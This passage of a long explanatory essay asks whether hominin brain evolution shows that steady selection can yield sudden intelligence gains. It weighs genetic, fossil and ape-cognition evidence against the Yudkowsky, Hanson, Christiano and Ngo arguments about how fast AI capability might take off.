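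Even an unbiased score would work poorly for ancient people. Most variants in a score are markers that lie near the DNA that affects the trait, and recombination weakens the link between the two over time and makes it vary between populations. A variant's effect can also depend on diet, disease and upbringing. The score also leaves out any variant that affected thinking 10,000 years ago but has since disappeared or spread to everyone. For the same reasons, a difference in scores between two populations doesn't show a difference in ability.

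A shift in the score predicts a much smaller shift in test results. On the podcast, the interviewer took a rise of one standard deviation to mean that the median had moved to the 85th percentile, which would be true of the score but not of test results. If the score accounts for 5 percent of the variance in test results, its correlation with them is about 0.22, and a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score predicts a rise of 0.17 in test results, or about 2.5 points on an intelligence test. This estimate assumes that the prediction works for people who lived in the Bronze Age.

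Selection can also reverse quickly. A study in Iceland found that the schooling score fell by about 0.1 standard deviations over the last century, apparently because people with higher scores had fewer children. This decline was about 16 times as fast as the long-term rise.

Other scores have not changed. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* tracked two scores in 3,244 ancient West Eurasians. The score for general cognition rose over about 18,000 years, much as in the larger study. The other stayed flat. It used only variants in regions of the genome that changed unusually fast in our early ancestors and that the researchers link to language. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* found no overall selection on variants associated with dyslexia over 15,000 years. These findings fit the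 idea that the genetic basis of language was in place long before farming, though a flat score has the same weaknesses as a rising one.

### One switch or many small steps?

A single late switch looks unlikely because geneticists have had a good chance to find one and haven't. In 2014, Prüfer and colleagues compared a high-quality Neanderthal genome with those of living people and listed changes in only 87 proteins that the living people shared and the Neanderthal lacked. Some of these changes have since turned out not to be universal among living people. A switch is still possible, because a change in how cells regulate a gene would be harder to recognise than a change in a protein.

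Many small steps would be much harder to see, and they could have achieved a great deal. Imagine that 10,000 variants affect brain size, that one copy of each adds one unit, and that half of all gene copies carry the version that adds to it. With a heritability of 0.5, the calculation is short:

- Genetic standard deviation: √(10,000 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 71 units
- Standard deviation of brain size: 71 ÷ √0.5 ≈ 100 units
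- Growth over 3.2 million years: 13.3 × 100 = 1,330 units
- Required change in frequency: 1,330 ÷ 20,000 gene copies ≈ 7 percentage points

Variants that rose in frequency from 50 to 57 percent could therefore account for all the growth in Gingerich's trend, without any sweeps. Real evolution would also have needed new mutations, because few variants last three million years. But the example shows why the rarity of sweeps is poor evidence that selection on the brain was weak or steady. Selection could have become ten times stronger for 100,000 years without leaving anything a sweep test would detect.

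The duplicated genes suggest that some genetic changes had larger effects. A gene that increases the number of neural stem cells in a monkey probably did more for hominin brains than one of 10,000 variants with tiny effects. So the genetic evidence best fits a few fairly large changes early on, among many small ones that continued into recent times. It is good evidence against the idea that a single late genetic change produced human intelligence. But we can't use it to determine whether selection on cognition rose when brains began to grow two million years ago, because the methods that could measure such a rise don't work that far back.

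## Does human evolution show that steady effort can produce a sudden rise in intelligence?

Human evolution probably doesn't show this. Yudkowsky, who made the best-known case that it does, argued in 2008 that selection on hominins had not sped up, but he conceded in 2013 that selection on their brains almost certainly had. He then relied on a weaker claim, that intelligence did not become much harder to improve as hominins became more intelligent. That may be true, but the evidence can't establish it, because a large increase in selection could have produced the same rise in intelligence even if improvement had become much harder.

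### Falling up the stairs

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued online about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake everyone else. They called this "foom", and their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

In one of these posts, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky guessed how humans pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees. Hominins that could model other minds became better at modelling their own, which made language possible. Language led to politics, which favoured those who could outwit others. In his view, natural selection worked at the same pace throughout, but each improvement opened the way to another, and "we fell up the stairs". He admitted that he had a sample of one.

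Yudkowsky also described the first nuclear reactor, to show how a regular process can suddenly change its behaviour. In 1942 physicists in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite in layers. Each neutron in the pile led, on average, to *k* new ones. If *k* is 0.9994, one neutron starts a chain averaging about 1,700 neutrons (1 ÷ 0.0006) before it dies out. At 1.0006, the value the physicists reached, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. He called this an inexact analogy for an AI that improves itself.

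His account of human evolution includes a stage at which politics increased the selection pressure for outwitting others, yet he concludes that selection did not speed up. Both can be true if total selection stayed the same while more of it acted on cognition. But in that case the pressure on cognition increased, so human evolution is not an example of steady pressure producing a sudden gain in intelligence.

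### What the fossils are supposed to prove

Yudkowsky made a more careful argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, based on how long hominins took to evolve. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder than the last, he argues, the stage from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken perhaps ten times as long as the stage from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it took less time. He accepts that these three names are an arbitrary choice, but thinks that brain size, tools, campfires and throat shape all improved at a roughly steady or slightly rising rate.

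He adds that if progress had become harder and harder, other species should have caught up. For example, chimpanzees could have acquired a simple language while hominins were slowly developing grammar. This assumes that chimpanzees were under similar selection, which is doubtful. Hominins also had close rivals until about 40,000 years ago, when the Neanderthals disappeared. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that the first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from reaching it, so the absence of other species at that level is weak evidence about how hard it was to evolve.

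The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work with 19 percent. If extra thinking had been of little use, brains should have shrunk to save energy. They grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better wiring had made extra brain tissue more valuable. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting.

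Larger brains do show that something raised the benefit of brain tissue relative to its cost, but better wiring is only one possibility. In a simple model, the benefit of a brain grows with the logarithm of its volume, so each extra millilitre adds less than the one before. The energy cost is the same for every millilitre. The best volume is then the value of thinking divided by the cost per millilitre, in arbitrary units:

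| Situation | Value of thinking | Cost per ml | Best volume (ml) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 900 | 2 | 450 |
| Better wiring makes the same tissue more useful | 2,700 | 2 | 1,350 |
| A new way of life rewards thinking more | 2,700 | 2 | 1,350 |
| Richer food makes energy less scarce | 900 | 0.67 | 1,350 |

Brains triple in size in all three cases, although the returns on added volume diminish throughout. Yudkowsky himself says the growth in brain size provides very little quantitative information about the returns on larger brains. He also thinks those returns may have levelled off recently, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than living people. If brains have shrunk since the Ice Age, his reasoning would also suggest that returns levelled off, although a more efficient brain could have become smaller without becoming less intelligent.

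The last step applies the curve to AI. Natural selection improved hominin brains at a pace that did not depend on how intelligent hominins were. An AI that can improve itself supplies its own effort, so its intelligence should rise faster as it becomes more capable. The result depends on how much intelligence each additional unit of effort produces. In the table below, *P* is the total effort so far, and a self-improving mind adds effort in proportion to its intelligence.

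| Returns on effort | Intelligence | Progress under steady outside effort | Progress when the mind improves itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | √*P* | Slows down | Steady |
| Constant | *P* | Steady | Exponential |
| Increasing | *P*² | Speeds up | Grows without limit in a finite time |

These formulas are only illustrations, and no real system could follow the last one for long. But they show why Yudkowsky cares whether returns diminished in human evolution. If returns did not diminish, and the same curve holds for AI, self-improvement should produce explosive growth. He expects an AI that is too weak to find useful improvements to get stuck, and a slightly better one to improve rapidly.

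Yudkowsky acknowledges that AI need not follow the same curve. He would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI as capable as *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach the human level, because evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* from scratch than to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. But he allows that engineers might match *Homo erectus* on most problems without building anything that works like its brain, just as they have built chess programs that don't play the way people do. In that case, their progress up to that level would be a poor guide to the remaining distance.

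### Selection on brains did increase

When Yudkowsky first sums up his case, he says a "steady pressure from natural selection" made hominins more intelligent. His reason is that evolution worked in essentially the same way throughout the history of mammals. But the premise that the pressure was constant is about how much of the selection acted on cognition, so this reason does not support it.

Later in the paper he concedes this. He says the total amount of selection has a limit, but selection can shift from one trait to another, and this "almost certainly" happened in hominins. Scorpions might compete on armour, whereas people are more likely to compete on brains. He even considers the possibility that selection on brains has been a thousand times stronger since *Homo erectus* than before.

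Yudkowsky accepts that stronger selection alone could account for the apparent acceleration in brain growth, even if each unit of selection achieved no more than before. He therefore gives up the claim that returns to selection increased and argues only that they did not fall much.

But higher pressure also makes that claim harder to defend. Suppose ability rose three times as fast after *Homo erectus* while selection on it was a hundred times as strong. Since the rate of improvement equals returns multiplied by selection, returns would have fallen to 3 percent of their earlier level. A similar fall for an AI would mean that self-improvement quickly became harder.

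Yudkowsky replies that the mathematics of mutations limits how far returns can fall. Mutations with small benefits spread slowly and usually disappear, so if the benefits had become tiny, brains would have nearly stopped evolving. Brains kept evolving, so he concludes that each successful mutation must still have brought a substantial improvement.

### Offspring are not intelligence

This argument allows a larger fall in the typical advantage of a helpful mutation than it first appears to. If that advantage fell from 3 percent to 0.1 percent, selection could still spread many such mutations at once in an effective population of 10,000. About 30 times as many would disappear for each one that succeeded, which would slow evolution a great deal but not stop it. Brains can also grow through small shifts in the frequencies of thousands of existing variants.

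A more serious problem is that the mathematics concerns surviving offspring, while returns for an AI concern ability. The two are connected as follows:

**advantage of a mutation = gain in ability × value of that ability in offspring**

The second factor is the selection pressure on cognition, which Yudkowsky concedes went up. If it rose tenfold, the gain in ability could fall to a tenth without changing the mutation's chance of success:

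| Period | Gain in ability | Extra offspring per point of ability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 point | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Later | 0.1 point | 1% | 0.1% |

Progress would slow if the same number of mutations succeeded in both periods. But stronger selection can also spread mutations whose effects were previously too small to matter, and these are generally more common than mutations with large effects. If ten times as many succeeded, ability would improve as quickly as before, even though selection was ten times stronger and each unit of selection produced a tenth as much improvement. Nobody knows whether this happened, but it is consistent with the mathematics.

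Yudkowsky recognizes part of this problem. He accepts that sexual selection could give small differences in ability a disproportionate effect on offspring if everyone tried to mate with whoever seemed cleverest. For example, if the cleverest of ten men fathers half the children, he does so whether he is one point ahead of his nearest rival or twenty. An AI trying to solve a scientific problem gets no such advantage from being slightly better than the next one. Yudkowsky says that the more this kind of selection occurred, the weaker the evidence human evolution provides about how much an AI would gain by improving itself.

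He nevertheless thinks it would take a "baroque interpretation" of the record to find diminishing returns. This seems too strong, because sexual selection is only one way to make intelligence more valuable. Group hunting or a larger stock of skills to learn could also do it. Either change would let smaller gains in ability spread, and both are ordinary explanations of why selection on cognition might have increased.

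### Is the curve a straight line?

The average brain volumes given by Tattersall and colleagues allow a rough check of Yudkowsky's comparison of the two stages. The midpoint dates are about 3.45 million years ago for *Australopithecus afarensis*, 1.55 million for early African *Homo erectus* and 120,000 for Ice Age *Homo sapiens*.

| Stage | Change in volume | Growth per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
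| *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* | 446 to 825 ml | 20 ml, or 3.3% |
| *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* | 825 to 1,499 ml | 47 ml, or 4.3% |

Brain growth did not slow down, whether measured in millilitres or in doublings of size, so Yudkowsky's description is fair, though incomplete. How much it sped up depends on the measure, and no one knows how either measure relates to intelligence. If each extra millilitre adds the same ability, intelligence rose more than twice as fast as before, but if each doubling does, it rose only about 30 percent faster.

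These long averages hide the probable slowdown in brain growth between about 1.5 million and 700,000 years ago. Steady pressure with steady returns should not have left brains almost unchanged for 800,000 years. Diminishing returns alone don't easily explain the slowdown either, because growth then picked up again in brains that were already larger. The more natural explanation is a change in either what selection favoured or what brains could gain from it. Such a change doesn't fit a smooth curve that an AI would climb faster, or one that becomes steadily harder to climb.

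### An enlarged primate brain

Yudkowsky also relies on the observation that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains. The main evidence comes from neuron counts by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes their method. They dissolve brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei are left, and shake the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly. Then they count the nuclei in small samples and use a stain to find what share come from neurons.

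In 2009 Azevedo and colleagues used this method on the brains of four men and estimated an average of 86 billion neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons. The ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain is also normal for a primate, and some other primates have a higher one. Only the total number of neurons is exceptional. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, people have about three times as many as gorillas and orangutans, and this might be enough to explain people's superior abilities.

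The evidence shows that the human brain follows the usual primate rules for size and cell numbers, but not that humans think like chimpanzees with more neurons. Counting the neurons involves dissolving the brain, which destroys all information about how they were connected, so two brains could have the same count and very different wiring. SRGAP2C, one of the genes found only in humans, affects those connections. Total neuron count is also a poor guide to intelligence across mammals, since an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, nearly all of them in the cerebellum.

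Brain volume is probably a reasonable guide to the number of neurons, at least for hominin fossils. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians* reports that the relationship differs between orders of mammals, so volume can mislead anyone comparing a rodent with a monkey, but hominins all belong to one order. In an experiment on animals closely related to one another, Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019) found that guppies bred for larger brains also had more neurons (*Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*).

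Yudkowsky thinks that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from better algorithms, meaning how the brain processes information, rather than from brain size. He argues that if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to produce a human, evolution would have done it much sooner, because organs can change size quickly.

Larger brains can evolve, but only if they are worth the energy they use. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that human ancestors overcame an energy limit that still restricts other apes. If each neuron needs about the same amount of energy, as the title of *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* implies, three times as many neurons need about three times as much. Brains could therefore have grown slowly because food was scarce, not because better algorithms had to evolve first. We can't tell from the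 slow growth how much of the improvement came from better wiring and how much from additional neurons.

### Hanson's alternative

Humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, but their technology is far more than three times as advanced. Hanson attributes this to humans sharing what they learn. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after he and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011, he argues that language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wider ranges made it more useful. Culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of the traits that support it. Once humans passed that threshold, they could dominate chimpanzees without any major advantage in brain design.

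In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson counts three times in the last few million years when overall growth became much faster and stayed that way, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He thinks better ways to share innovations were the main cause each time. The gains also became more widely shared, since chimpanzees got nothing from human inventions but countries that industrialised late still benefited from industry. Hanson therefore expects improvements in AI to spread among many developers instead of putting one system far ahead of the rest.

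His threshold would also turn gradual change into a sudden gain, but the gain would be in what a population knows. Culture explains part of the difference between a chimpanzee's termite stick and a spacecraft, and the larger that part is, the less selection on individual intelligence explains.

Yudkowsky accepts that credit must be divided between culture and individual intelligence, but thinks each depends on the other. He argues that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. He also doubts that every important threshold is behind us. People communicate by slow speech and cannot copy skills directly, so they may be only slightly past the threshold for sharing knowledge. The printing press also brought large gains long after language did. But he recognises that the first small amount of sharing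 could matter more than all later improvements, since a thousand individuals who share a little might achieve more than a hundred million who share nothing.

Hanson's explanation is more convincing for recent technology than for the whole human lead. People made enormous technical progress after the Ice Age without any sign that their brains had grown. But chimpanzees raised in human homes have grown up surrounded by human culture, and although some have learned many signs, none has learned a language as a child does. Hanson points out that most animals refuse to work for people even when they are clever enough to understand what people want. That might explain why chimpanzees don't do useful work for us, but it explains less convincingly why they don't learn to talk. Individual minds probably had to improve before culture could make so much of the difference. According to *Yudkowsky Contra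 Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano took up some of Hanson's arguments again in 2018 and added new ones.

### Reasoning from the one lineage that succeeded

Humans are the only species on Earth that can ask how they became intelligent, and they would find that evolution had produced intelligence no matter how unlikely that was. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. They imagine one universe where intelligence evolves on most planets with life, and another where it evolves on only 1 in 10^1000 of them. In both, every civilisation that looks into its past will find that intelligence evolved on its planet.

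Philosophers disagree about what such a civilisation should conclude. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. You were certain to be in those rooms after heads but had only a 1 in 100 chance after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101.

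Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that many people exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number, which cancels the evidence from the room and leaves heads and tails equally likely. Applied to evolution, the assumption strongly favours a universe where intelligence evolves easily, because far more observers would exist there. Shulman and Bostrom note that some will object to settling a question about biology with so little biological evidence. Under self-sampling alone, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence of how hard it was.

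Other evidence is less affected. Octopuses, crows and elephants became clever separately from our ancestors, and our existence did not require them to. The timing of evolutionary steps is also evidence. Suppose many people each have an hour to pick several locks, and we hear only from those who succeed. Even if one lock usually takes 10 hours and another 100, the successful people will have spent a similar time on each, on average, because anyone who took longer failed. In the same way, the very improbable steps towards intelligence should be spread fairly evenly over Earth's history. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our line split from the chimpanzees'.

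Yudkowsky goes further and thinks the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is too short for even one very improbable step. Whether he is right depends on when the step became possible. Earth should remain habitable for roughly another billion years. If the step became possible only six million years ago, and we know only that it happened before the planet became uninhabitable, the chance that it happened this early is about 0.6 percent. But if any clever mammal could have taken it over the last hundred million years, it had much more time to happen by chance. A single lucky step could also look like a sudden gain under steady pressure, and it would be a poor guide to the next improvement in intelligence.

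Brains grew separately in Neanderthals and in *Homo erectus* in Java, and our existence did not require this. Large brains were therefore probably not a rare accident once early *Homo* existed, unless these lines had all inherited the same lucky change. We have no similar evidence about science or advanced technology, because only one species has produced them.

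## Did humans pull ahead because evolution began to select for something new?

Humans probably pulled ahead at least partly because evolution began to select for something new. Learning from others almost certainly came to matter more to hominins than it had to their ape ancestors, and it is the ability in which young children most outdo apes. Paul Christiano argues that this change in selection explains the human lead, and that AI development will have no equivalent. His conclusion about AI is less certain than his premise about hominins, because nobody knows whether apes could have evolved culture easily if selection had favoured it, or whether culture was of little use until other abilities had grown.

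### A target that moved

Yudkowsky conceded in 2013 that selection on hominin brains had increased, but he treated the increase as a complication. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), an essay on how fast AI will transform the world, used a change in selection to explain why humans pulled ahead. Christiano expected what he calls a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 percent a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown. At 3 percent a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

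Humans and chimpanzees look like a counterexample to gradual progress, because human brains are only about three times as large but human technology is vastly more powerful. If selection had favoured technology in both lineages, a modest change in brains would have produced an enormous improvement in technology, and the same could happen with AI.

In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano argues that selection on chimpanzees has hardly favoured technology, science or the accumulation of culture. He says these abilities overlap only partly with what a chimpanzee needs, so simple changes might make chimpanzees much better at them. The abilities that bring more offspring can also change quickly as a species and its surroundings change. Natural selection doesn't favour traits for their benefit to distant descendants, and an individual who passes on knowledge gains far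 less from it than the group does.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce a jump. Suppose selection for finding fruit incidentally improves social learning by 1 point per 1,000 generations, while direct selection would improve it by 20. A population that switches after 200,000 generations (five million years) gains 200 points before the switch and another 200 in the next 10,000 generations (250,000 years). If selection had favoured social learning from the start, the population would have gained all 400 points at a constant rate in 20,000 generations (500,000 years).

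Christiano says AI developers will aim for usefulness throughout, so usefulness should rise smoothly even if there are jumps in abilities that nobody was aiming for. He admits that the target often changes while a single AI system is being trained, but he doesn't think it changes for the field as a whole. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who wrote *Continuing the takeoffs debate* in 2020, named this the changing selection pressures argument.

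### Children and apes on the same tests

If selection began to favour culture in hominins, people should differ from apes most in the abilities that culture requires. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on the same 16 tasks. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and a care centre in Indonesia, and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. The children had been talking for about a year and were still years from starting school.

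Ten tasks concerned the physical world. They included tracking a hidden reward as it moved, choosing the larger of two amounts, and using a stick to reach something. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying the solution to a problem. The table gives the share of correct responses.

| Ability | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
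| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Herrmann and colleagues argue that if people simply had more general intelligence, the children would have led by a similar margin in everything. They conclude that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, which children then use to acquire most of the other abilities that set adults apart from apes.

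The contrast depends partly on a few tasks. Without the social learning task, which had only three trials per participant, the children's lead over the chimpanzees in the social tasks falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The tie on causes and tools depends on a single trial that required using a stick, in which 74 percent of chimpanzees succeeded but only 23 percent of children did. On the other three tasks in that group, the children averaged 80 percent and the chimpanzees 63. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctively human ability may be an understanding of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, rather than social skill alone.

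Guessing could also hide differences. Participants could succeed by guessing on nine of the ten physical tasks but only two of the six social ones. In a choice between two cups, an animal that knows the answer 20 percent of the time and otherwise guesses will score 60 percent on average. One that knows it 60 percent of the time will score 80, so a 40-point difference in knowledge becomes a 20-point difference in scores.

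Other researchers have used the tests widely. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* lists ten more primate species that have taken some or all of them, as well as a second sample of chimpanzees and four species of parrot. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* mentions that bonobos performed similarly to the original apes.

Some later results suggest that the tests are less informative about general intelligence than they seemed. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and found that, unexpectedly, they did about as well as apes. In the later study, ravens also matched the great apes. Baboons and ravens have much smaller brains than chimpanzees, so either brain size matters little for these tasks or the tasks are too easy to show what a larger brain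 can do. If they are too easy, the tie between children and chimpanzees is weak evidence about their general abilities.

The experimenters were also human, so only the children were copying their own species, and it's unclear how much this hurt the apes' performance. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that this mattered, and that the apes in their own study were bolder than the children in unfamiliar situations. They also cite dogs, which do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. People have bred dogs for only some tens of thousands of years, so dogs are an example of social abilities changing quickly after selection changed, though they have not developed anything like human culture.

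Selection for social learning may improve other kinds of thinking too. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are fairly sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In similar zoo conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems, more cautious and more able to restrain themselves. This is only one comparison, and the two species differ in other ways. But the result is a reason to doubt that selection for culture would have improved only cultural skills.

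These studies support Christiano's claim that human evolution favoured something that ape evolution favoured much less or not at all. They can't show that the missing ability would have been easy for apes to evolve.

### Why do other animals have so little culture?

Ngo thinks the answer to this question largely determines what the human case implies for AI. He grants that chimpanzees have good general abilities, such as memory, and social ones, such as recognising faces, but says they lack the cultural skills of language, imitation and teaching. Parrots can form words, but no animal except humans has even a simple language. Ngo considers three explanations and gives a rough probability that each is the most important.

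| Why other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's probability | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills are of little use without near-human general and social abilities | 40% | Usefulness could jump once those abilities are in place |
| The skills would be useful, but selection does not directly favour them | 45% | Progress could be smooth if developers reward the right abilities |
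| The skills are too complex to evolve without near-human general and social abilities | 15% | New skills could come quickly once their foundations exist |

Only the middle explanation fits Christiano's argument well. Ngo also favours it by a small margin, but he gives the other two a combined 55 percent.

Selection might fail to favour a useful skill because culture requires at least two individuals. Language doesn't help a speaker nobody understands. Speakers may also lie, and listeners who learn something valuable may give nothing back. If a chimpanzee loses feeding time worth 0.02 offspring by showing another how to crack nuts, and the learner gains 0.1, selection will work against teaching strangers.

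Relatives are different. Under a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, selection favours helping a relative when

**relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper**

Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, so teaching one has a benefit of 0.05 against a loss of 0.02. Ngo makes the same point without the numbers. Many kinds of altruism seem to have started among kin and spread from there, and the biologist Kevin Laland thinks language did too. Chimpanzees already help one another in some ways, so if simple culture would have been even more useful to them, it is odd that it never developed.

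Ngo still gives this explanation the highest probability because he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills. He bases the claim that culture is useless until late partly on the way its value rises as copying becomes more reliable, and partly on Robin Dunbar's work linking larger brains to larger social groups, where culture may be worth much more. He finds the complexity of cultural skills the hardest to judge. Infants learn language very easily, but that ability may have required a long series of adaptations or come mostly from ways of thinking that apes already had.

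### Can AI developers overlook something simple?

Even if natural selection missed an easy improvement, people might miss one too. Ngo gives the example of neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. Most AI researchers dismissed them after *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book on the networks' limits. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted that it could transform chimpanzees' prospects.

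An overlooked idea can bring a bigger jump if computing power grows before someone finds it. Suppose a system's ability is the square root of its computing power, and a new method raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6. With 100 units of computing power, ability rises from 10 to about 16. With a million units, it rises from 1,000 to about 4,000. Ngo is unsure whether real insights work this way. If cheap computing replaces insights instead of magnifying them, progress should be smoother, because computing power grows steadily.

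He also doubts that developers can always reward what they want. They may instead train an AI on whatever is easy to measure and hope that useful abilities follow, as he thinks happened with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Those abilities would then be by-products, like chimpanzees' cultural abilities, and Christiano's own reasoning implies that by-products can improve suddenly.

People can work around an AI's weaknesses, which lends some support to Christiano's view. An animal that does nine tasks well but can't avoid leopards will die, whereas an AI that fails at one task in ten can still be useful, because a person can do that task. AI's usefulness may therefore rise more smoothly than its individual abilities do.

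Ngo gave a 50 percent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement to AI. A reader commenting on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* argued that Christiano needs both to be true. If the two are independent, his argument has a 15 percent chance of succeeding (0.5 × 0.3), yet Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Ngo replied that each of his questions was a stand-in for a broader one, so at every step he became less confident that he was still discussing the right thing.

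Another commenter, Rohin, thought that Ngo had misread the argument. He said evolution was never selecting for culture, so it had not stupidly overlooked it. He compared it to a student who studies physics for years, then needs abstract algebra and learns it quickly. The student's algebra improves suddenly, but nobody would call the earlier years an oversight. Rohin expected AI progress to be continuous even if people were no better than evolution at finding improvements, provided that they kept choosing systems for their usefulness. On this reading, overlooked improvements matter less than abilities nobody is selecting for, so Ngo's worry about by-products becomes his best objection.

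### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section and then argued with him in a text chat. He accepted that progress should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for general intelligence, but thought Christiano had drawn the wrong lesson from humans.

Yudkowsky argued that hominins evolved to chip hand axes and outwit one another, and that the same mental abilities later let them design nuclear power stations. Selection had never favoured skill at nuclear physics in any animal. Evolution also adds genes slowly, so he reasoned that a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have opened up a huge range of new tasks. He concluded that such changes are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that AI researchers could come across one.

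This is a good reply to anyone who thinks changed selection explains everything. Humans can do nuclear physics even though evolution never selected for it, so some ability must have been useful far beyond the tasks it was selected for. But the power station took many brains to build, and much of the range Yudkowsky attributes to a general mind comes from centuries of accumulated knowledge. An animal selected for absorbing knowledge would have that range too.

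Christiano had argued that the human case could change anyone's mind only so far. Call intelligence "lumpy" if small improvements in design can bring enormous gains in ability. If it is lumpy, a jump like the human one was certain to occur, let's suppose. If it isn't, a jump could still occur because selection changed. The evidence can then multiply the odds of lumpiness by at most one divided by the probability that changed selection would have produced the jump anyway. For someone who begins with a 20 percent belief in lumpiness, the limits are as follows:

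| Probability that changed selection would produce the jump anyway | Largest multiplier on the odds | Highest final belief in lumpiness |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 10% | 10 | 71% |
| 2% | 50 | 93% |

Yudkowsky did not dispute the arithmetic, but objected that theories which explain away the few contrary cases often deserve a low prior probability. He also complained that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default without describing a curve that would both fit human evolution and predict smooth progress in AI.

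Yudkowsky concedes that selection on brains increased, which makes a figure of 2 percent hard to defend. But Christiano's argument requires the increase to have been large enough to produce the human jump without any lumpiness, and nobody has measured how large it was.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed just as much about how technology usually develops. Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's design but far less than 10 percent of humans' impact on the world. He suggested that technology can jump in the same way, and asked which cryptocurrency had 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions a year before Bitcoin appeared. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes his view as a warning that progress can look gradual in retrospect, once people know which measure to plot, even if it did not look gradual as it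 happened.

Christiano answered that big leaps are common in neglected areas and for single projects, but rare at the frontier of a field where many people are spending a lot of money. He thought DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo improved so suddenly because a large laboratory had entered a field previously led by individual programmers. He expected spending on AI to become so large that nobody could repeat this. He also argued that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one should have been able to do it in a month.

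Christiano used human history as an example of a gradual handover. He said culture overtook genetic evolution when the two were equally fast, and didn't have to become infinitely fast to do so. Yudkowsky asked when in hominin history that had happened, and Christiano did not give a date. A date would be hard to give because there is no common scale for comparing genetic improvements with cultural ones, such as a better spear.

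Yudkowsky replied to the point about investment that the important prototype often appears outside the areas that get the most money. The Wright brothers, for example, spent very little compared with what people were then spending on transport. He also found it plausible that developers would reach general intelligence with a system simpler than a chimpanzee's brain, which is most of what Christiano's argument about selection was meant to establish. But he argued that developers could then give that system a hundred times as much computing power, whereas no hominin could suddenly grow a brain a hundred times as large. So smooth progress up to the first general system would not guarantee smooth progress afterwards.

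Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a bet that would settle the matter but didn't find one that night. Christiano expected AI to become steadily more valuable in one industry after another. Yudkowsky's view was compatible with that until a system became powerful enough to end the world.

### Learning that used to die with the learner

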